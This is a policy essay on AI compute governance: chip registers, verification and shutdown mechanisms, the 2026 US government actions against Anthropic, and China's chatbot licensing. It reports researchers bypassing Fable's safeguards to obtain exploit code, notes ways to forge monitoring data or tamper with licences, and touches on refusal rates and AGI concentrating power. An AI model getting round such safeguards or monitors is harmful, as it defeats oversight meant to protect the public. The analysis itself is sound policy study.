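A chip register is a government list of who makes, owns and houses AI chips. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), owners would also need permission to resell their chips. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and governments would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of chips this way.

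Finding the last 1.5% of chips could require much more intrusive searches of offices, warehouses and homes. Plan A would leave those chips unfound, because the project calculates that a secret programme using so few would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

MIRI's draft treaty is stricter. It would cap any unmonitored facility at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft starts to require approval, and about four years to reach its ban at 10^24. The limit would therefore affect university laboratories and medium-sized companies with their own small clusters, as well as the largest AI companies.

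Inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But an inspector who counts chips also sees a site's layout, its security and perhaps its military work. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

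Many developers rent chips instead of owning them, so a register of owners would miss them. Customer identity checks, like those banks carry out, would cover these developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies confirm the notice before providing the chips. The scheme would at first cover only large training runs. It would give the government a list of who was training what. If it grew into a licensing system, as the board suggests it could, developers without a licence would be unable to rent the chips.

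Congress is close to adopting its own tracking law, the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026 the last key senator agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which greatly improves its chances. How much it would reveal depends on the final text. In March a House committee passed a version that did not force companies to build location tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). Another version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would require built-in location checks.

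Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to do this. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says these location checks do not enable government surveillance. That seems fair, since the method can barely distinguish neighbouring countries. But the version of the bill PolicyRisk describes would also order a study of "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and let the Commerce Department require those checks later.

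### Switching chips off

Plan A's chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests another option, in which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the compute they had added since signing it, so neither could use it to race ahead. By then, however, hospitals, banks and factories might depend on those chips, which would let each government cripple much of the other's economy.

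A domestic regulator could use a quieter method called offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that perform a set amount of computation, then stop or slow down until the owner obtains a new licence. Companies could add this feature to existing chips within about a year by updating the chips' built-in software, although a skilled attacker might tamper with it or forge a licence.

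Offline licensing would give officials more discretion than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, because they could decline to renew a licence without finding an imminent danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow refusal when, for example, a chip's owner has links to a "disallowed actor", and someone would have to decide who counts as one.

Another proposal is model locking, in which chips encrypt a model as they train it and an oversight body holds the key. The developer could train and test the model but could not release it without the body's permission. This would protect against theft and hasty releases, but not against a developer that misused the model internally. It would also require redesigned chips, which could take up to five years.

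### Controlling research and published models

Research is harder to police than chips because ideas can't be traced to a factory or serial number. A government enforcing a ban on certain AI research would have to find out what scientists were writing and telling one another. Some campaigners would go further than MIRI's proposed ban on research towards superintelligence. In the online debate about Plan A, one wanted governments to dissolve the AI laboratories and outlaw funding AI researchers or training new ones. Such a law would apply even to students and academics who had never used a large data centre.

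Governments have tried to suppress dangerous knowledge before. In 1979 the United States obtained a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the order did not keep the ideas secret. A newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case six months after obtaining the order.

Plan A, by contrast, would require companies to publish their research. This would not restrict what anyone could say, and the public would learn as much as officials. But companies would lose their trade secrets, which are a large part of what their investors have paid for.

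Plan A would, however, forbid companies to train new open-weight models after 2030. Officials would need to watch only the few companies able to build strong models, and would not search anyone's computer for old copies. Users would lose out, because someone who runs a model on their own machine does not have to show their questions to anybody, and a medium-sized company can keep its files on servers it controls. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to the companies that sell closed models.

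Defenders of open-weight models add that these models protect even people who never use them, as strong encryption does. If enough people use a private tool, using it isn't grounds for suspicion, and everyone else can switch to it if they come to distrust the authorities. This is a good argument for keeping some private option, but a terrorist could use the same privacy, and a model stripped of its safeguards, to design a virus.

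### Whether chips resemble uranium or medicines

In an online essay, a computing expert who had advised the US government on chip exports disputed the comparison that supporters of chip controls often make with uranium controls. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can monitor it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have so many legitimate uses that a government trying to stop only the dangerous ones would have to monitor the rest too, intruding on everyone who relies on the chips. After months of searching for a technical way to avoid this, the expert concluded that there probably wasn't one.

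The expert also feared that whoever ran the system might abuse it. Strict control over such an important resource would give its holder great power, and with many democracies weakening, a leader might use that power to stay in office permanently. The expert thought the outcome could be worse than human extinction because it could include vast suffering. In the same essay, however, the expert considered some export controls and customer checks justifiable. The objection is mainly to supervising what people do with chips, and it is much weaker against a list of who owns them.

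The uranium comparison also works better for some dangers than for others. To limit the size of training runs, officials need to know how much computing goes into a model, which is a little like weighing uranium. To stop somebody from using a finished model to design a weapon, officials or the AI company must look at what that person asks it.

In July 2026 Scott Alexander answered similar complaints about Plan A by comparing its chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can see. Alexander, a psychiatrist, admits that the system produces endless forms, missed prescriptions and sometimes crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. He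 thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate because they are fewer and belong to larger companies. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th among American industries in strictness of regulation, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

The comparison is convincing for factories but weaker for users. The medicine databases record which patient received which drug, and some states let the police consult them without a warrant. A similar database for AI would record what each user asked a model for, which is close to what the computing expert feared. It would also reveal far more about a person than a drug record does, because a drug has only a few uses.

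Alexander also argues that the US government already has comparable rules and that hardly anyone protested. He says the Trump administration introduced customer identity checks, physical security guarantees and independent chip testing in January 2026. The rule he appears to mean is narrower than his list suggests. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that it covers exports to China and Macau, and that it loosened an earlier policy under which officials presumed they would refuse export licenses. American companies buying chips for domestic use do not have to meet these conditions.

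The rule shows how a control on hardware can also give the government information about users. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must give the Commerce Department lists of intended cloud customers in China, Russia and six other places, including customers whose parent companies are based there.

Alexander concedes that Plan A would mean heavier regulation of the chip industry, possibly a temporary tax on consumer devices, and the end of new open-weight models. He suspects that open-weight models might disappear anyway, because companies may not want to give away a model that cost $10 billion to train. Plan A's substitute is a duty to publish research, which should let about ten companies in three to six countries stay near the frontier. But Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on new open-weight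 models and leave out the duty to publish. Its citizens would then lose models they could run privately without gaining a wider choice of companies.

### Checking chips without reading conversations

The computing expert's conclusion about the technology may not always hold, because engineers are working on checks that reveal less. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much of it goes to training. They cannot yet verify what is happening inside a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to check some agreements, and that serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years.

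| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What it could reveal beyond compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now, with access | Site layout, security, possibly military work |
| Location check by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100 chips | The chip's rough location |
| Chips' own power and temperature readings | Available, but owners can forge them | When the machines are busy |
| Offline licensing | Possible within about a year, but open to tampering | How much computing each owner does |
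| Limits on data flow between machines | Under study | How much data customers send and receive |
| Network taps | Prototypes | Potentially every question and answer |
| Tamper-proof supervising processors | Several years away | Whatever their designers make them report |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Too slow for large models | In principle, nothing |

Limits on data flow are attractive because nobody has to read the data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that they use only the amount and rate of communication. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge updates, while chips that answer customers mostly send text. If a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, sending one full update over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours, which is far too slow for ordinary training. But developers are learning to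 train models with less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Customers who want video also need much more than 10 megabytes per second, and a higher limit would leave more room for cheating.

A network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. An auditor then repeats a small random sample of the computations to see whether the results match. If the inspecting government controls the computer used for this check, it may see customers' questions and the developer's secret methods. In a more private design, the government receives only hashes, short codes that stop matching the records if anyone alters them. The records stay in the data centre, where a sealed computer can check a few of them and report only whether they comply.

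Even the private design would give a government a powerful tool for controlling how people use AI. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains that the evidence could identify each run of a model, the hardware it used and when it ran. The system could check that data centres run only approved models, and only for permitted uses. A government that later prohibited certain political uses could enforce the ban with the same equipment.

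Zero-knowledge proofs would be the best answer to the computing expert's objection. They let a data centre prove mathematically that it ran a permitted program without showing anyone the data. In one small experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as running the model. At that rate, a data centre that spent 0.1% of its computing on proofs could check one in every billion words or word fragments it produced. That might still expose large-scale cheating, but long conversations could multiply the computing needed for proofs by another ten thousand.

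Kokotajlo expects the monitoring equipment to cost a few billion dollars at first and to add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The timetable is less certain. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology could be ready in one or two years, but Friedman reports that the project's own assessment rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says the taps still need demonstrations and pilots. The UN board reports that expert views on checks built into hardware range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A government that had to enforce a halt next year would therefore rely on inspectors and crude shutdowns. These methods would reveal little about individual users but could cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

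### Whether governments would keep Plan A's safeguards

One reviewer objected that Plan A explains how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how the countries would decide what companies may do with it. In the scenario, governments forbid a training method if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The World Trade Organization, by comparison, has a procedure for settling disputes before they become trade wars.

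The reviewer thought this gap would make governments reluctant to sign. No instrument can show that AI research has become dangerous in the way that radar can show a missile launch. Leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree, and each side might suspect the other of wanting to press the switch for an unrelated reason. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks open research and the threat of mutual shutdown would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. His answer defends the plan as a sketch, but a country would want to know how disputes would be settled before it let a rival switch off its data centres.

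The reviewer's other main complaint was about privacy. Under Plan A, some consumers would get "zero data retention", meaning that AI companies would not store their conversations. By the reviewer's account, the plan caps the computing covered by this promise at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The equivalent of another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion under no promise. If the world reached all three caps, about 99.9% of the computing would carry no promise of deletion. With no new open-weight models, people would have few private alternatives when nearly every business and political campaign might depend on AI.

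The safeguards would also be easy to drop. Each government would watch the other closely for secret training, because cheating would threaten its own security. Neither would have much reason to check whether the other was respecting its citizens' privacy, and both might like to see more of what their own citizens were doing. Another participant in the debate argued more generally that any plan to limit AI has a similar version in which the governments running it keep the controls for themselves, and that those governments could agree to adopt that version.

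Kokotajlo replied that every proposed plan has this problem, and that Plan A at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how developers train it. He thought a group of governments that included some democracies would be much less bad than a single dictator. Another defender expected that companies would compete on privacy once they could no longer compete on capability, and that European governments would audit one another's AI before trusting it with state secrets. The reviewer doubted that governments would extend such protection to ordinary foreigners.

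Kokotajlo also said that Plan A would still work tolerably well without the open-weight ban and with far more computing under zero data retention. Dropping the ban would be risky, and one of the plan's authors accepted that terrorists would probably use open-weight models to engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. Still, if the plan can work without its most intrusive features, legislators could refuse to approve them. They could also make the monitoring powers lapse if independent auditors found that companies had stopped deleting conversations, giving officials a reason to protect privacy.

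## How governments have used power over AI companies

The United States has no AI agency, but its government used older laws against Anthropic, a leading AI company, twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon moved to exclude the company from military work, and in June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two strongest models. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a government review. These cases are few, but they show how officials behave when they can stop an AI company from selling its product.

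### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

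Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Older Claude models kept working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that businesses that had built the new models into their software had to find every program that relied on them, including those that switched to the latest model automatically.

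Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

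Neither ground fits the order easily. Fable's customers send it questions and get answers, but never receive the model. The Commerce Department said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to let the department control remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner.

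In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as such information. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, so this theory would justify that restriction only if Fable's safeguards could not reliably block such instructions.

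Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow bypass and said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of it. The company argued that recalling every developer's models over such bypasses would halt nearly all frontier releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

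According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a different account. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyberweapon usable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If so, the company had some informal warning but still had no chance to answer the evidence in writing before the order took effect.

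In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the bureau consults other departments on ordinary licences but had not done so for this order because the rules did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). None of these statements includes the evaluation. Anthropic later tested other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. This weakens the government's case considerably, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the restricted model back on sale.

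The order ended in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign staff. On June 30 another letter removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help officials test them, and a significant amount of computing power for government research.

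Many of these promises may be good policy, and some continued work the company was already doing. But no statute made them a condition of lifting the order, and a company whose best products are off the market cannot easily refuse. The order may also have influenced the company's competitors. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Pre-release testing is voluntary under Trump's June executive order, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. That threat makes the voluntary scheme work much like a licensing system, but one with no deadline or right of appeal.

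No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) describes something similar in a long dispute over files for 3-D printed guns. In 2021, before a judge could rule on a request to block the State Department's export rules, the government argued that the case was moot because the department no longer controlled the files. Officials can therefore use a legally doubtful power, withdraw before a judge rules, and remain able to use it again.

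### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court against the government when the June letter arrived. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, under terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

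On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep unreliable or hostile suppliers out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats were contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

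Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to file two lawsuits.

Anthropic won in California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, which it wrote after taking two of them. The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic might disable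 or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and Anthropic could have corrected this misunderstanding if the government had asked. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors' other dealings with the company.

Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law she had considered, but held that this one depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can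 Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law did not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

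The Pentagon had a reasonable interest in this dispute, because an army should not have to buy a product whose supplier decides which lawful missions it can be used for. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But the government abused its power by also trying to ruin Anthropic's other business. Anthropic estimated that the measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then Lin had blocked the measures with a temporary injunction. The courts gave Anthropic real protection in this case, but it needed enough money and lawyers to fight two legal battles at once, which a start-up might not have had.

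### New powers or old ones

Opponents of an AI agency can fairly say that these cases confirm their fears. The same president would appoint the agency's leaders, and an agency with approval power over every frontier model could pressure every frontier company. Supporters can answer that officials did all this without an agency, using laws that Congress wrote for weapons parts and foreign saboteurs. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A well-written licensing law would have specified those steps in advance.

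The FRONTIER Act's emergency order gives a concrete comparison, because it would let the same Commerce Secretary stop a model.

| | Export order of June 2026 | Supply chain law upheld in Washington | FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger officials must find | Risk of military intelligence use; emerging technology essential to security | Supply chain risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
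| Company's chance to reply first | None | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent | A hearing, which can follow a provisional order |
| When it ends | "Until further notice" | No fixed date | 45 days if provisional; 90 if final, but renewable |
| Review in court | Very limited | Federal appeals court | Federal court, after a final order |

Courts have limited power to review the export order because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, but not merely that they weighed the evidence badly.

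The June order would have been much harder to justify under the FRONTIER Act. If weaker models could already do what the Amazon researchers made Fable do, stopping Fable would have prevented little harm, let alone a catastrophe. But the Act alone might not have prevented the order, because the Secretary could still have relied on export law unless Congress also restricted that power. Anthropic's draft bill tries to do this.

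The Pentagon case shows the limits of procedural safeguards. The supply chain law that the D.C. Circuit considered promises a company notice and 30 days to respond, but officials can skip these steps for urgent national security reasons, which Hegseth claimed to have. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated the procedural failures as harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. By that reasoning, the chance to respond matters less the more determined an official is to punish a company. A court could read the FRONTIER Act's safeguards just as loosely.

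It is less clear whether the June order was a punishment. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. On the other hand, officials did ask OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and they lifted the June order after 18 days. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The evidence of retaliation is far stronger in the Pentagon case, where Lin had the officials' own words and documents.

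The two cases are a stronger reason to replace the old powers than to leave things as they are. They are also a reason not to create an agency while keeping the old powers, because officials could then choose whichever law gave the company the fewest rights.

### China's registration of chatbots

China's system shows how a government can use a permanent approval requirement to control political speech. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The registration is officially a filing, but it works as a licence because the company cannot lawfully launch until the authorities accept it.

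To register an AI model in China, a company first tests its service and sends the results, its keyword lists and a description of its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there run their own tests and pass the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

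A technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. The first are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image. Others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A company must keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of those questions. Political control begins before the model is trained, because the company must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

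The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A developer therefore can't pass the test by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all, because the chatbot also has to give approved answers.

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models more than 100 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Some of the difference may come from training on an internet that China already censors. But censored data would more naturally produce wrong or one-sided answers than refusals, so much of the gap probably comes from companies obeying the Chinese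 government's rules.

The effect on developers is harder to measure. Baidu showed Ernie Bot to the press in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August, when Chinese authorities approved the first group of services. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model failed its first review for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guesswork and conversations with other companies. A company that does not know why it failed is likely to censor more than the rules require.

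Approvals have nevertheless become common, even though the licensing system is intensely political. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. It does not publish the number of refusals, withdrawals or companies that never applied, so these figures don't measure how much the system discourages companies.

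The rules also do not cover research, or AI that a company uses internally without offering it to the public, so DeepSeek could train a strong model without first satisfying the censors. The government softened the rules before adopting them. An April 2023 draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which was impossible, and the final version requires only that they take effective steps to improve accuracy. Chinese models are some months behind American ones, but the shortage of computing power explains that gap better than registration does. China's experience is therefore fairly weak evidence that approval stifles innovation at the frontier, but strong evidence that a government can use approval to control the information people get from AI.

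An American agency would not start with a list of political answers that AI models must give, and the Constitution would limit its ability to impose one. The federal government can still apply pressure as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and officials decide what counts as neutral.

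### Broadcast licences and political pressure

American broadcasting shows how political pressure can work even where the law forbids censorship. Since 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has licensed radio and television stations that serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", under a law that denies it any power of censorship. But stations must renew their licences, and few owners want to anger the president because officials might then interpret the public interest against them.

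Both Democrats and Republicans have used US broadcasting regulation against their critics. Until 1987, the FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues. In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976), the former television executive Fred Friendly described how Democrats in the early 1960s organised fairness complaints against right-wing radio stations, hoping that the cost of answering them would make the stations drop the programmes. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon said on tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of its two Florida stations. The Post kept both, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending them took more than two years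 and cost over $1 million.

In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly threatened action over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel's show off the air the same day and brought it back six days later, after a public outcry. The FCC had issued no order, so ABC had nothing to appeal. A measure of the danger that counts only revoked licences would leave out this episode and the other two.

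Some evidence suggests that the pressure affected ordinary programming. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987, when the fairness doctrine ended, to about 28% in 1995. Music was also moving to FM in those years, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast, so the end of the doctrine explains only part of the increase.

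The government's power over AI companies could be weaker than its power over broadcasters in one respect and stronger in another. The Supreme Court allowed closer regulation of broadcasters in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and that reasoning does not apply to AI models. But a station usually keeps its licence for eight years, whereas a frontier developer may release several models a year and need approval for each, so it would depend on the agency's decisions much more often.

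### Limits on officials

The most useful American precedent on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a state board's permission before showing a film. The Court held that a board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court itself and prove that the law did not protect the film. Any restriction before that court ruled had to be brief, and the ruling had to come quickly. By contrast, the June order applied indefinitely unless Anthropic could persuade the Commerce Department to grant a licence.

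It is uncertain whether *Freedman* would protect an AI developer. The argument for protection is strongest when someone publishes a model's parameters or research about the model. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was speech and that requiring an export licence to publish it was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. The argument is weaker for a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The argument is weakest when the government limits the size of a training run, because such a limit restricts the use of machines regardless of what anyone wants to say.

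Congress could write *Freedman*'s protections into a licensing law without waiting for the courts to settle this. The government would then have to prove a defined danger to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill would require. When the science is uncertain, that rule will let some dangerous models through, but requiring companies to prove that their models are safe would let officials refuse almost any model. A reasonable compromise would put the burden of proof on the company for a few capabilities that testers can measure, such as help with making biological weapons, and on the government for everything else.

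Officials should also have to give reasons. In her August ruling, Lin relied on earlier cases holding that, except in a real emergency, the government must notify an organization before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The Pentagon could have done this with little effort. Publishing the findings would help even more, since competitors could see whether the agency treated them alike. The agency would have to keep some details of a bypass secret until the developer had fixed it, but the government could have said in June what Fable could do that other models could not.

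Deadlines protect companies only if missing them has a consequence. Under Anthropic's June framework, for example, a provisional stop would lapse automatically at the deadline. Courts could also keep a case open after the government withdraws an order if officials could easily reissue it. American law already allows this in some circumstances, but a clear rule in the statute would have made it harder for the June order to escape review.

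Informal pressure is the hardest form of government power to control. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to make private companies punish or suppress someone else's speech. But a company has to sue to use that rule, and it may prefer to stay quiet if it will need the same officials' approval for its next model. Congress could require officials to write down every request to delay or restrict a model and publish it within, say, 90 days. The public would then learn about the pressure even when companies gave in.

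## Who gains power if AI is left unregulated

A critic of state power has to compare an AI agency with what would happen without one. Several companies now sell similar models, but that may not last if AI takes over the work of improving itself. Many supporters of regulation expect an unregulated race to concentrate power more than any agency would. Some opponents expect AI to spread widely unless regulators stop it.

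### How a race could concentrate power

A lead that hardly matters now could become decisive if AI takes over AI research. If that made progress ten times faster, a company whose AI took over six months before its nearest rival's would make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival reached the same stage. The rival could narrow the gap by stealing or copying the leader's work, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader down.

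Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends this reasoning to an extreme case in *AGI and World Government* (2026), in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes the world's government in all but name. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Whoever builds it first decides whose instructions it follows. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm its rivals. Forethought treats this as one possibility among several, including one in which competitors soon catch up and little changes.

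Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worries about the same outcome. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, which leaves the public well behind the people inside the companies. He also says that superintelligence, unlike nuclear missiles, would be useful to a president trying to win a domestic political struggle. Outsiders can't object to a system they don't know exists, and the project had argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy makes the concentration of power worse.

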